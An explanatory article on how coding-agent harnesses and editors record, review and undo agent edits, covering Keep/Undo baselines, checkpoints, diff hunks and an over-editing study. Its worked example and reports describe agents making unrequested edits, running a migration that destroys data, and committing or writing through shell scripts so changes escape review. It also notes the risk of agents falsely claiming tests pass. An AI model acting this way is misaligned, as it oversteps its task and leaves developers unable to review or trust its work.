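# Reviewing and undoing the changes made by coding agents in code editors

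## How a coding agent changes a project

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read a project's files, change them and run commands in response to a request in ordinary language. Some agents work inside a code editor, such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) or Cursor. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, began in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands, and now also have editor extensions. Because a single request can change a dozen files and a database, editors that host an agent let the developer inspect and undo its changes.

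Earlier assistants worked in a chat window and could, as Anthropic puts it, "only respond with text you must apply yourself". A developer therefore had to handle every line that entered the project, even if only to paste it. An agent usually changes the project before the developer reads the new code, and the developer may never read it.

### A turn, step by step

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model produces text. The harness is the ordinary software that sends the model its instructions, offers it a set of tools and carries out its tool calls. A tool is a function with a name and arguments, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. Claude Code has 43 tools, while Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, has one. According to UT Austin's lecture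 slides *Coding agent fundamentals*, "Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool", so the harness is the natural place to record a change, or to stop and ask permission for it.

A turn is everything an agent does in answer to one request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a turn in Codex. The harness puts the developer's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. Bolin notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a short example in which the agent is asked to fix failing tests. It runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests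 again.

The turn ends with a message to the developer, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". This message is model output, so it can be incomplete or wrong. Barbaste and colleagues found a rule in Claude Code's instructions that forbids the model to claim all tests pass when the output shows failures. To know what a turn did, a developer needs a record from the harness or from the files themselves.

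### Edit tools and shell commands

An edit tool is a function the harness provides for changing files, and the editor can record the changes it makes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes in detail the edit tool of OpenDev, an open-source agent. The model supplies a passage of old text and the new text to replace it. The tool checks that the file hasn't changed since the agent last read it. It then looks for the old passage, first exactly and then through eight looser comparisons, because models often get spacing or indentation wrong. If the passage matches in more than one place, the tool rejects the edit. Otherwise it saves a backup, makes the replacement, collects any errors that the editor's code checker reports, and displays the changed lines. Among other agents, Claude Code accepts only an exact passage that occurs once in the file, while Codex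 has the model write a patch in Codex's own notation. In each case the harness can determine which file changed and what it contained before and after the edit.

A shell command is a command the agent runs in a terminal. It can do nearly anything the developer could do there, including starting programs that change files in their turn. OpenDev's shell tool blocks certain dangerous commands outright, answers the yes-or-no questions of package installers, moves long-running servers into the background, trims long output, and stops a command after 60 silent seconds or ten minutes in all. None of those stages notes which files the command altered. The harness has the text of the command and whatever the command printed. (OpenDev takes Git snapshots at each step as a separate safeguard.)

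An agent can often make the same change with an edit tool or a shell command. For example, `sed -i 's/plan/tier/g' billing.py` replaces "plan" with "tier" throughout a file, even inside longer words such as "explanation". According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, Claude Code's developer kit can rewind changes made by the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools. It does not undo what `sed -i` did to a file unless a tool such as Write or Edit had also modified that file. Similarly, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, VS Code's list of agent changes awaiting review does not include edits from terminal commands and scripts.

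The model's choice of tool determines which route a change takes. Claude Code's instructions discourage the model from using the shell because "Using dedicated tools allows the user to better understand and review your work", but the shell remains available. Barbaste and colleagues called prompt text "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism" after finding that another agent's instructions described a check that its code did not contain. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of coding agents, describes Mini-SWE-Agent as having no dedicated tools and reading, searching, editing and executing through the shell alone. An editor that lists only edit-tool changes would therefore list none of this agent's changes.

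### The vocabulary of Git

Most software projects already use Git, a program that stores the history of a set of files. The working tree is the project's files as they currently are on disk, including any changes Git hasn't stored. A commit is a snapshot that Git adds to the project's history, with an author, a date and a message. A developer stages changes to select them for the next commit.

A diff is a display of the lines added and removed between two versions of a file or project. It groups them into hunks, each a run of neighbouring changed lines:

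```diff
 def monthly_price(customer):
-    return PRICES[customer.plan]
+    return PRICES[customer.tier]
```

The first line is unchanged and shows where the hunk sits. The minus sign marks a line removed in the new version, and the plus sign marks a line added. Editors often let a developer decide on each hunk separately. For example, a July 2026 release of the code editor Zed added views for staging, unstaging or restoring a single hunk (Zed, 2026).

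Git stores a project's state only when somebody makes a commit, and an agent may change a file ten times between commits. A checkpoint saves the state at a point in the agent's session so that the developer can restore it without having made a commit. Cursor had checkpoints by version 0.44, which kept them after the editor reloaded. A user's post in the forum thread *Wonder what the changelog is for 0.45.0* dates that version to December 2024. Roo Code (2025), an agent extension for VS Code, introduced checkpoints as an experiment in February 2025, and GitHub (2025) listed them among the highlights of VS Code's own July 2025 release. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (2025) announced them for Claude Code on 29 September. Products differ in what their checkpoints save, and Anthropic describes its own as a way to recover quickly within a session that does not replace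 Git.

### An example: renaming a column

Suppose a web application stores each customer's subscription level in a database column named "plan", and a developer asks the agent in the editor to rename the column to "tier". The agent searches the project and uses its edit tool to change 8 files, producing 14 hunks. Twelve of these are part of the rename. The developer didn't ask for the other two, which change a timeout and reformat a function.

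The agent then runs a shell script that rewrites 3 more files of test data. Next, it runs a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, on the developer's local copy of the database. The migration adds the column "tier" and drops the column "plan" without copying its values, so the subscription levels in that copy are lost. Finally, the agent posts a notice about the new name in the team's chat. Apart from the 14 hunks, all these results of the agent's actions are side effects, meaning they are not recorded file edits.

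Extras like the timeout and the reformatting are a common nuisance. Barbaste and colleagues found that six separately developed agents have instructions against them in very similar words. Mistral Vibe, from the French company Mistral, has one of the shorter versions: "When fixing X, leave Y alone." The newest instructions for Codex no longer include the rule, which may mean that its models no longer need it. Neither extra in the example is necessarily a mistake, but the developer has no reason to expect a rename to change the timeout. The more of the 14 hunks make the same one-word substitution, the easier it is to miss the one that does something else.

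### Where the changes land

An agent's edits may first appear in an editor buffer, the text that the editor holds in memory for an open file. A buffer can differ from the file on disk until somebody saves it. In VS Code, the agent's edits are already on disk while they await review, and version 0.44 of Cursor made its agent save automatically. The application and its tests therefore run on the new code before anyone has read it. OpenDev checks for intervening changes by looking at when the file on disk last changed, so it cannot detect lines that a developer has typed but not saved.

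The column rename changed 11 files on disk. The editor's list of agent edits shows only the 8 that the edit tool changed. Git's diff also shows the other 3, which contain test data, if Git tracks them.

Git's diff may not show every change an agent makes, because most projects have a list of files for Git to ignore. The list typically includes installed packages, build output, and a `.env` file with passwords and settings for one machine. If a shell command changes an ignored file, the change may also be missing from the editor's list of edits. The developer then learns of it by reading the agent's command log or by running into the consequences. The checkpoints in Cline, an agent for code editors, also cover files that Git does not track.

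Some changes happen outside the source files. A development server, the program that runs the application on the developer's machine, holds code and data in memory, and OpenDev leaves such a server running after the tool call that started it has returned. The damage in the example is also outside the source files, in the local database. If the migration exists as a file, a diff can show its two instructions, add and drop, but not how many rows had a value under "plan" or that those values are now missing.

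Remote services are the furthest from the editor. An agent can reach them through shell commands or through tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside programs offer functions to an agent. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits the files and network connections available to Codex's own shell tool, does not cover MCP tools, which must enforce their own limits. Anthropic states that actions on remote databases, APIs and deployments cannot be checkpointed. In the example, the remote change is only a chat message, but within an hour colleagues may have read it and renamed things in their own code.

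### Three decisions for the developer

Action approval is permission given to an agent before it carries out a step. A setting determines how often the agent asks for it. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before every file edit and shell command. In another mode, it edits files and runs simple file commands such as `mkdir` without asking, but still asks about other commands. In automatic mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, without asking the developer. VS Code can require approval for edits to particular files, and Microsoft gives `.env` as an example. Approval is the only decision by the developer that could have prevented the loss of the "plan" values or the chat notice. The developer has little information when making it, because a request to run a migration may show the name of a script and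 little about the rows it will affect.

The user keeps or undoes an agent's edit after the agent has made it. In VS Code, each change by Microsoft's Copilot agent starts as a pending edit, which the editor marks as not yet kept or undone. Keep clears the mark, while Undo restores the earlier text without changing the conversation with the agent. In the example, the choice applies only to the 14 hunks, not to anything else the agent did.

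Committing adds the changes to the project's history, from which colleagues will eventually receive them. Microsoft stresses that Keep neither stages nor commits anything, so a developer who has kept every edit must still decide whether to commit. Sometimes the agent commits before the developer does. In July 2026, the instructions of Claude Code and two other agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues still forbade commits unless the user asked for them. Mistral Vibe had deleted its ban and now tells the model how to write a commit, and the newest Codex instructions do not mention commits. None of the eleven sets of instructions lets an agent push commits (send them to a shared server) on its own initiative.

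In VS Code, staging a change automatically keeps the pending edit. A developer who stages all 8 files to commit the rename also keeps the new timeout and the reformatted function, whether or not they have read either one.

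## What accepting or rejecting an edit does

A pending edit is a difference between the file on disk, which contains the agent's change, and the baseline, an earlier version that the editor has stored for comparison. The editor colours the lines the agent changed and puts a pair of buttons beside them. VS Code labels the buttons Keep and Undo, while Zed and Google's Antigravity use accept and reject. In VS Code and Cursor, the new lines are usually already in the file while the developer decides whether to keep them, even though the labels suggest that the agent is waiting for approval.

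### Asking before the write or after it

Some agents use a consent-first design, in which the harness shows the developer a diff and writes to the file only if the developer approves. Claude Code's manual mode works this way. A refusal leaves nothing to clean up, because the file never changed. The drawback is that the agent has to wait for approval before it can run the tests on an edit and discover any mistakes. The column rename touches eight source files, so the developer would have to approve at least eight edits before the agent could test the finished rename.

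In a write-first design, the harness writes each edit as soon as the model produces it and marks the lines as pending. The agent can run the tests, fix what fails and finish its turn before the developer looks at anything, but the unreviewed code is already in use by then.

If the developer does nothing, a consent-first editor keeps the old code, while an editor that applies edits before review keeps the new code. In *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, a post on Google's developer forum, ivan_terrible questioned why Antigravity, Google's editor for coding agents, asks users to accept or reject diffs. Accepting a diff seemed to do the same as ignoring it, since the code was already there and a Git commit would include it either way.

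The first reply said that Accept "Integrates the proposed diff into your active file", which is how a consent-first editor works. When the user asked again, another reply described Reject as a one-click clean-up that can return the file to its state before the change, which fits a write-first editor. Neither reply explained what Accept does if the text is already in the file, though it still has a function in a write-first editor with a baseline.

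### What Keep and Undo change

Take one of the files in the column rename. It reads the subscription level from the column "plan" and, further down, sets a timeout of 30 seconds. The agent changes the column name, as the developer asked, and also cuts the timeout to 5 seconds. In outline, a write-first editor deals with this as follows:

1. Before the agent's first edit to the file, the editor stores a copy as the baseline.
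2. The edit tool writes the new text to disk.
3. The editor compares the file with the baseline and displays each hunk as a pending edit.
4. If the developer presses Keep, the editor copies the hunk's new lines into the baseline.
5. If the developer presses Undo, the editor copies the baseline's old lines back into the file.

| Moment | Baseline | File on disk | Pending edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | plan, 30 s | plan, 30 s | none |
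| After the agent's edits | plan, 30 s | tier, 5 s | column name, timeout |
| After Keep on the column name | tier, 30 s | tier, 5 s | timeout |
| After Undo on the timeout | tier, 30 s | tier, 30 s | none |

Choosing Keep for a hunk updates only the baseline, to match the file, while choosing Undo changes only the file, to match the baseline. The two versions are then identical in that hunk, so the editor has no difference to show.

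Keep doesn't change the file, so the tests give the same result before and after it. But it does remove the old lines from the baseline, so a developer who keeps the timeout edit by mistake no longer has an Undo button for it and must restore a checkpoint, use Git or retype the old value of 30.

The diff also combines pending edits from different turns. Suppose the agent changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 5, and the developer neither accepts nor rejects the edit. If the agent raises the timeout to 10 in the next turn, the diff shows 30 becoming 10, without the 5, because the baseline still has 30. The practical reason to press Keep in a write-first editor is to separate the edits the developer has dealt with from later ones. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor chat is not giving the keep button similar to vscode*, a user described VS Code's Keep as a way to "establish a new baseline" without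 a commit. Without the button, the user wrote, each review in Cursor also contained the changes from every earlier task in the session.

If the editor only compares the baseline with the current file, a line the developer added will look like one of the agent's. The editor can avoid this by adding the developer's line to the baseline too. This is easy where the agent hasn't changed the file, but there is no clearly correct way to update the baseline when the developer corrects half a line inside a pending hunk.

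### Keep and Undo in VS Code

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about when VS Code saves an agent's edit. According to Microsoft's online guide as of November 2026, pending edits are already on disk. An official tutorial from June, *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, describes them as proposals that "are not saved until you explicitly accept them".

The guide is right. It is the later of the two and gives a consequence that anyone can check: the application and its tests run on the changed files. The tutorial's description of Undo All also supports this, because the button "rolls back" the files the agent touched, and there would be nothing to roll back if the agent had written nothing. The tutorial probably uses "saved" loosely to mean "final". A developer who took the word literally could leave 14 hunks pending, run `git commit -a` to commit a small fix of their own, and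 commit all 14 hunks too.

Keep and Undo apply to a single change, a file or all pending changes, and by default the editor jumps to the next pending change after each decision. Staging a change also keeps it, presumably because a developer who has chosen a change for the next commit has already decided to accept it.

Not every VS Code session has these buttons. It depends on the harness and on the window in which the session runs:

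| Session | What the developer reviews | Keep and Undo |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot harness, editor window | Pending edits, with diffs also available | Yes |
| Local harness, editor window | Pending edits | Yes, until Microsoft removes this harness |
| Claude or Codex harness, editor window | Diffs of saved changes | No |
| Agents window | Diffs in a Changes view | No |
| Cloud session | Diffs in a pull request, a proposal to merge a branch | No |

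Whether a developer has Keep and Undo depends on the harness, not the model. As VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* explains, a developer who selects a Claude model in a Copilot session is still using the Copilot harness, and so still has Keep and Undo. Someone who runs Anthropic's own harness in the same window does not. The name "Local" is misleading because it refers to the harness built into VS Code, and several of the others can also run on the developer's machine. Microsoft plans to remove the Local harness in February 2027. After that, only Copilot sessions in the editor window will have Keep and Undo, unless Microsoft adds them elsewhere. Microsoft labels the Copilot list of pending edits experimental.

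In sessions without the buttons, the agent still writes its changes to the files. A developer who dislikes the new timeout can change it back by hand, discard it through Git or ask the agent to revert it. In the Agents window, the developer can select the lines in the diff and attach a comment, and the agent then makes the requested edit and resolves the comment.

The Agents window also has a "Mark as Reviewed" button, which records that the developer has reviewed a file. It applies to a whole file in the view of a branch's changes. VS Code clears the mark if the developer or the agent changes the file again, but the cleared mark doesn't show which lines are new. Keep is more precise, because after a later edit to a file whose earlier edits the developer has kept, only the new lines are pending.

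In local sessions, a setting can also make VS Code keep pending edits automatically after a countdown, which the developer can stop by hovering over the controls. The code doesn't change when the time runs out, because the edits are already in the file, but the highlighting and the Undo button disappear. Microsoft advises anyone who keeps all edits this way to review the changes in the Source Control view, VS Code's panel for Git, before committing them.

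VS Code can require an agent to show a diff and get approval before it saves an edit to certain files, such as `.env`. The developer lists patterns for these files in a setting. Microsoft's example also protects the JSON files in the `.vscode` folder, where a project keeps its editor settings. Asking before saving makes sense for files like these because a program might read a bad password or setting before anyone undoes the edit.

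### Cursor's move to automatic keeping

Cursor used to ask developers about each change. Its late 2025 documentation described a prompt to review all changes once the agent had finished and a floating bar for accepting or rejecting each file. To keep only some lines, a developer could reject the unwanted ones and then click "Accept all", or accept the wanted ones and then click "Reject all". The documentation described this as controlling which changes "are applied", although Cursor's agent had been saving its edits automatically since version 0.44.

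Cursor 3 came out on 2 April 2026. Cursor's *3.0 · Changelog* doesn't mention any change to the Keep and Undo buttons. It mainly covers the Agents Window, a new interface for running many agents in parallel (VS Code's window of the same name is a different product). Some users learned of the change when the buttons disappeared. In *Why cursor3.0 no accept button?*, Cursor's staff explained that agent changes "are now applied automatically" and that a setting called Inline Diffs would bring the buttons back. When the setting is on, Cursor shows coloured lines with Keep and Undo; otherwise it keeps every edit without asking.

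It is less clear than that reply suggests whether this was a new default. In *Cursor 3.1*, another thread about the missing buttons, staff said the user had probably clicked "Enable auto-keep" in a popup after updating, which turns Inline Diffs off. In *How to I bring back Keep ALL*, they suggested that the user had done so by accident, and admitted that it was confusing to call the feature auto-keep in the popup and Inline Diffs in the settings. A Cursor changelog entry, apparently older than version 3, already described diffs as appearing only in the review panel by default. A user of the ordinary editor could therefore have lost the buttons because of an update, a click in the popup or an earlier default.

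By design, review in the Agents Window compares the working tree with HEAD, Git's name for the latest commit on the current branch. Staff confirmed this comparison in *Diff-iculty seeing what's changing* and said that developers could not yet accept or reject separate blocks after each turn. Developers can stage, unstage or revert whole files, according to a staff reply in *When using 'Agents Window', should Approve/Undo diffs be visible and actionable*. To see only the latest turn's changes, they have to commit or stage the earlier ones first.

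At its release, users opened the Agents Window with a command, but by August it opened by default. As a result, a user in *Inline Review feature with keep/revert missing since recent updates* could not find the Inline Diffs setting, which exists only in the older Editor Window. The user suspected a difference between Windows and Linux because a friend on Linux still had the keep and revert buttons. Staff thought the friend was almost certainly using the Editor Window.

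The fullest statement of the users' case is *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, in which a paying customer objected to "an Agent that writes first and asks questions later". The customer wanted a list of the places changed in each task, and to accept or reject each one. Instead there was one button for the whole conversation, labelled "Review +1181 -413" for the lines added and removed. A second user wrote that the agent often gets 90% of the code right and one or two changes wrong, and that this was the only thing keeping them from moving to the new window.

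Other users wanted to accept or revert all changes at once. In *Missing “Accept All Files” and “Revert All Files” in Cursor 3*, Luiz called Cursor 3 unusable without these controls. Staff replied that users no longer needed to accept changes, since they "land automatically", and could revert them with a "Discard All Changes" button.

The staff told the customer with the 1,181 added lines that users could still decide on each change, but that the default in the Agents Window had shifted towards reviewing the whole session. They suggested the Inline Diffs setting, or Plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan before editing any files. They also suggested turning off Auto-Run, after which the agent "should ask for confirmation before applying changes". They gave no date for bringing back the old default and pointed to a related thread with 386 likes.

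Part of the customer's complaint was about timing, but the old Cursor was probably less different in that respect than it seemed, because its agent also wrote its edits to the files before the developer reviewed them. Automatic keeping removed the baseline that let developers separate one turn's edits from the next and undo a single hunk. Turning Auto-Run off doesn't make up for that loss, because the developer then has to judge each edit before the agent has tested it.

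Cursor's Editor Window still had the buttons in November 2026, in version 3.29.15, when a user reported being unable to dismiss the "Keep all changes" bar. Later versions may have another name, since a page on Cursor's site is now headed "Cursor is now Grok Build".

### Junie and Zed

Junie, JetBrains' coding agent, has the developer review changes by file. According to JetBrains' *Diffs and review* (2025), when the agent finishes a task, a panel lists every file it added or changed. The developer can revert individual files, then accept or reject the result as a whole. To undo the new timeout, the developer has to either revert the whole file, which also undoes the renamed column, or correct the timeout by hand.

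Zed's *Agent Panel* explains that, by default, the editor requests approval before the agent uses any tool. After the agent makes its edits, the developer can also accept or reject each hunk or the whole set, either in the files or in a tab that gathers all the changes. Since a 2025 release, Zed has also cleared its review marks from agent changes that the developer commits.

Rejecting an edit by mistake can do more harm than accepting one by mistake, because rejecting removes the agent's work from the files. Zed's *Releases* (2026) records that version 0.226.4, released in March, added a way to undo "reject all".

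### Edited files missing from the list

All these controls depend on the editor correctly tracking which files the agent changed. SimonDucak, in *Chat review UI omits some Agent-edited files*, reported that Cursor's agent had edited five files, all visible in Git, but the list in the chat contained only four. The user overlooked the fifth and almost opened an incomplete pull request. Cursor's staff called this a known class of bugs and explained that Cursor builds the list from the changes its review interface is currently tracking, "not from a record of everything the agent wrote". If a file still has a pending edit from an earlier turn, a new edit to it may not register as a separate change, in which case the file drops off the list even though the new edit is on disk.

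The fault had already appeared in Cursor 3.8, released in June 2026. In *List of changed files is missing entries*, a user of that version saw only two of three edited files. The user had committed the earlier changes but had never pressed Keep, so Cursor still treated them as pending when the new edits were made on top of them. VS Code makes this mismatch less likely by keeping edits when the developer stages them, and Zed does so by clearing its marks after a commit.

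As a workaround, Cursor's staff suggested keeping or undoing all changes before sending the next request, or committing them and closing the review. They told SimonDucak, who was on version 3.13, that no fix had shipped. We can't tell from these threads how often files go missing, and SimonDucak could not reproduce the fault reliably, but the staff explained its cause, so it was not just a user's misreading.

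Another bug hid changes even when the file was on the list. According to a staff reply in *Cursor's Agent automatic apply changes to my files*, from version 2.5.24, when an agent changed several files or functions, Cursor could show only the first diff and apply the rest silently. The Review panel also left out those changes. In *Keep / Undo buttons missing and “Discard to checkpoint” not reverting changes*, staff explained that the Keep and Undo buttons disappear along with the diffs, so the developer could neither see such a change nor undo it from the editor.

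When lp1641 (2026) reported the problem in March, a staff member turned off a feature flag, a switch the company controls remotely, and the diffs came back. In *Incomplete agent diffs*, about version 3.0.13, the staff said they had shipped several fixes but the problem still returned occasionally when an agent made many changes.

The list can also keep showing files the developer has already dealt with. In *Review panel doesn't dismiss, rendering it useless*, staff said that the panel tracks every edit made during the chat, whether or not it is still pending, so it doesn't clear after the developer accepts, rejects or commits changes.

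Cursor does not track changes that an agent makes through the shell. *Code changed generated by python script is not included* describes an agent that noticed a repeated pattern and wrote a Python script to update all the files together. None of those files appeared in the list. Cursor staff recommended telling the agent to edit files directly, but warned that it would not always follow this instruction. In a later thread, *Agent edits made via the terminal (script/shell writes) don't appear*, they called the gap "a limitation of the current architecture". They also asked the user why the agent had used the shell, and whether its edit tool had failed or the edits had seemed to need too much text.

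That user, danpetreamd, proposed taking a snapshot of the project before and after each turn, or comparing it with Git, and listing whatever differs. This would catch scripted changes because it compares the files themselves, regardless of which tool changed them. But the editor could no longer reliably identify who made a change. If the developer types in a file while the agent is working, both sets of lines end up in the same comparison. danpetreamd wanted human edits in the list too. A comparison with Git would still miss ignored files, and a snapshot would cover them only if the editor copied them as well.

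In the column rename, the 14 hunks came from the edit tool, so they should appear as pending edits in a Copilot session in VS Code's editor window, or in Cursor's Editor Window with Inline Diffs on. The developer can keep the 12 that belong to the rename and undo the new timeout and the reformatted function. Neither list includes the 3 files changed by the script. Cursor's Agents Window uses Git's diff, so it should also show those files if Git tracks them, but the developer can revert only whole files there.

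Undo All would leave this project worse off than keeping every change or properly undoing them all. It would return the 8 source files to "plan" while the test data still used "tier", and the restored code would look for a column that the local database no longer has. Contrary to VS Code's June tutorial, the workspace would not be "exactly as it was before".

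## Dividing a multi-file change into parts that can be judged

A developer who wants to keep only some of an agent's changes has to divide them into parts. Editors use hunks for this because a program can compute them from two versions of a file, without knowing what the code does or what the developer asked for. Researchers have also tried grouping changes by purpose, by which functions call each other, and by the program's architecture. Engineers at Meta rank the parts of a change by how much human attention each one needs.

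### How two versions of a file become hunks

GNU's *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023), the manual for a standard diff program, defines hunks as groups of differing lines between stretches of lines common to both files. The program must therefore find the common lines before it can show a hunk. It looks for a longest common subsequence, the longest list of lines that occur in both files in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. The lines outside that list are the difference, as raygard explains in *Diff and Longest Common Subsequence (LCS) with Hunt/Szymanski and Kuo/Cross algorithms* (2022).

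Take a shortened file from the column rename, eight lines long if we count the two blank ones:

```python
def level(customer):
    return customer.plan

def price(customer):
    return PRICES[customer.plan]

def charge(customer):
    return send(customer, timeout=30)
```

The agent changes "plan" to "tier" in lines 2 and 5, and the timeout from 30 to 5 in line 8. The other five lines are the longest common subsequence of the old and new files. If the old file has *m* lines, the new file *n*, and the subsequence *L*, the diff contains *m* + *n* − 2*L* changed lines. Here that is 8 + 8 − 10 = 6, three removed and three added.

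A program can find the subsequence by looking for a path across a grid, with the old lines along the top and the new lines down the side. A step to the right removes an old line, and a step down adds a new one. A diagonal step keeps a line, which is possible only where the old and new lines are identical. A path from the top left corner to the bottom right with the fewest steps right and down gives a shortest diff.

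Strictly speaking, this file has three hunks, but most tools merge neighbours. By default, Git adds three unchanged lines of context on each side of a change, and joins two hunks if their context meets or overlaps. Any two changes with six or fewer unchanged lines between them therefore land in one hunk, and Git shows the whole file as a single one:

```diff
@@ -1,8 +1,8 @@
 def level(customer):
-    return customer.plan
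+    return customer.tier
 
 def price(customer):
-    return PRICES[customer.plan]
+    return PRICES[customer.tier]
 
 def charge(customer):
-    return send(customer, timeout=30)
+    return send(customer, timeout=5)
```

Git's patch mode prompts the developer once for each hunk, so here it would give one prompt for both the rename and the timeout. The developer can have Git split the hunk or can edit it by hand, but has to notice the timeout first. The number of hunks in a change depends partly on the tool's settings. If the timeout had been 20 lines further down, it would have been in its own hunk.

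### Moved functions and rewritten files

Two files can have several longest common subsequences. GNU's example is a file with the lines a, b, c and another with c, b, a. If the diff program matches c, it removes a and b from above it and adds b and a below. If it matches b, it changes a into c at the top and c into a at the bottom. Both diffs are correct and equally long, but they suggest different edits. Git's *diff algorithm option* lists four algorithms, and Myers is the default. Another, patience, tends to give more readable diffs of code but not always the shortest ones, according to *[PATCH] Documentation/diff-options* (2018), a proposed addition to Git's manual.

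None of these diffs can show that code moved. Suppose an agent moves a 30-line function to another file and shortens the timeout inside it. The diff compares each file only with its own earlier version, so it shows 30 lines removed from one file and 30 added to the other. The one altered line looks like the 29 that only moved. Git has an option that colours moved lines differently, which would make the altered line stand out. The two hunks also depend on each other, because undoing only the removal leaves two copies of the function and undoing only the addition leaves none.

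When an agent rewrites a whole file, the editor can show the result as one hunk the size of the file, so the developer can't reject individual changes. *Cursor Overwriting Entire File Instead of Applying Patches*, a forum post about a March 2026 version of Cursor, describes minor edits that appeared as 490 lines removed and 490 added. Rewriting a file doesn't have to cause this, because a diff program will still match any lines that the model reproduced exactly. Perhaps every line differed in something invisible, such as the characters that mark line endings, or perhaps Cursor didn't compare the old and new text at all.

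GNU diff has options that ignore changes in spacing, which would remove a purely reformatted function from the diff. These options are risky in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition, because they can hide a change in what the program does.

### Which combinations of hunks make sense

Hunks group changes by their position in the text, so two edits with the same purpose fall into separate hunks if they are far apart, and two unrelated edits share a hunk if they are close together. The editor still lets the user accept or reject each hunk as if it were independent of the others.

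Leaving aside the script's 3 files, the column rename has 14 hunks, and the developer can keep or undo each one. That makes 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 combinations. The 12 hunks that rename the column must stand or fall together, which leaves two possibilities for the group. The new timeout and the reformatted function are independent of the rename and of each other, with two possibilities each. So only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations leave source files that agree with one another, and the other 16,376 mix the old column name with the new one. (Of the eight, only the four that keep the rename also match the local database, where the column "plan" no longer exists.)

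Some dependencies between hunks run in only one direction. If one hunk adds a function and another calls it, the developer can keep both, neither, or just the new function, but not just the call. Neither the hunks nor the buttons beside them show this dependency.

The developer can undo the timeout hunk alone and restore the 30 seconds, because nothing else in the change relies on the new value. Undoing just one of the 12 rename hunks breaks the program, because one line then uses "plan" while everything around it uses "tier". In some languages the compiler would reject this immediately, but in Python the error appears only when that line runs, which could be in a monthly billing job that no test covers.

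### How many edits nobody needed

Undoing hunks one by one is worth the trouble only if agents often make changes that the task didn't need. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measured this in November by automating the same operation. The study collected 7,660 successful patches for benchmark tasks, written by GitHub's Copilot command-line agent running 18 models. A program divided each patch into blocks of changed lines, joining blocks separated by at most one unchanged line. It then restored one code block at a time to its original text, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if they still passed.

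Most of the patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from Python projects. On these tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally did the task. Much of the extra editing was welcome or harmless, since 61% of it was tests and 13% was documentation. In the average agent patch, 11% of the code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, about 20% were unneeded in the agents' patches and 21% in the developers'.

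These averages count every patch equally, but larger patches have a higher share of unneeded code. Pooled across 6,596 SWE-bench patches, 3,753 of 14,591 code blocks were unneeded, or about 26%. A developer reviewing a large change should therefore expect a higher share of unneeded code than the average.

The comparison with developers also depends on what counts as needed. Benchmark tests don't exercise everything a good fix does, so Goel and colleagues also compared the program's behaviour with and without each block. They also counted a block as needed if its effect matched the behaviour of the developer's patch. Unneeded code then fell to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers, so developers had less of it, reversing the earlier result. This check favours developers somewhat, because it uses their own patches as the model answer.

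Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while writing the fix itself, and few were left over from debugging. Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues probed, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for instance by suppressing an error on some nearby input. The new timeout in the column rename is one such edit. The tests pass with or without it, but users on slow connections may notice the difference.

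Goel and colleagues tried two ways to remove such blocks automatically, which would save reviewers work. In the first, the model had to justify each block of its own patch and drop those it couldn't. This removed only 36% of the unneeded code, though 66% of what it removed was unneeded, and 1.8% of the patches stopped working. The second method removed a block if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task.

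Reverting blocks one at a time also makes some pairs of blocks look unneeded when at least one of them is needed. If an agent adds the same check for a missing value in two places, the program still works when either check is removed, but the bug returns when both are. A developer who tests each Undo separately and then applies them all can bring back a bug in the same way.

### Grouping by purpose

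The 14 hunks of the column rename serve three purposes: the rename, the timeout and the reformatting. If an editor grouped them by purpose, the developer would have three decisions to make, accepting or rejecting each group. The eight possible results would be exactly the coherent combinations of hunks.

A tangled change is one that mixes purposes. Developers made many of them before coding agents existed, and researchers have written many programs to separate them. *D-Diff* (Muto, Ueno and Hayashi, 2026) reports that some use fixed rules, others cluster a graph of the changes, and recent ones use a language model. What counts as a single task varies between projects, so an automatic split rarely matches what the developer wants, and someone has to correct it.

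D-Diff is a tool for making that correction between two consecutive commits to one file. It shows three versions of the file side by side: before the first commit, between the two, and after the second. The developer shifts a change from one commit to the other by editing the middle version or by moving a hunk or a single line into it. Muto and colleagues let developers move single lines because a hunk can span dozens of them.

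The researchers tested D-Diff on 8 computer science students, who each did four tasks with it and four with VS Code and its GitLens extension. Each task was a pair of real commits in which the researchers had moved a fifth of the changed lines to the wrong commit. D-Diff cut the median time from 530 seconds to 230, but accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.55). The speed gain may be partly due to the task design, since the tasks required moving lines back, which D-Diff makes easy.

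The results on lines that served two purposes at once are more useful for agent changes. Four of the eight tasks contained such lines, and participants did poorly on three of those tasks. They could edit part of a line, but the main difficulty seemed to be noticing that they needed to. An agent creates this problem when it rewrites `send(customer.plan, timeout=30)` as `send(customer.tier, timeout=5)`. The developer can't keep the rename and reject the new timeout by selecting hunks or whole lines, so they have to retype the number.

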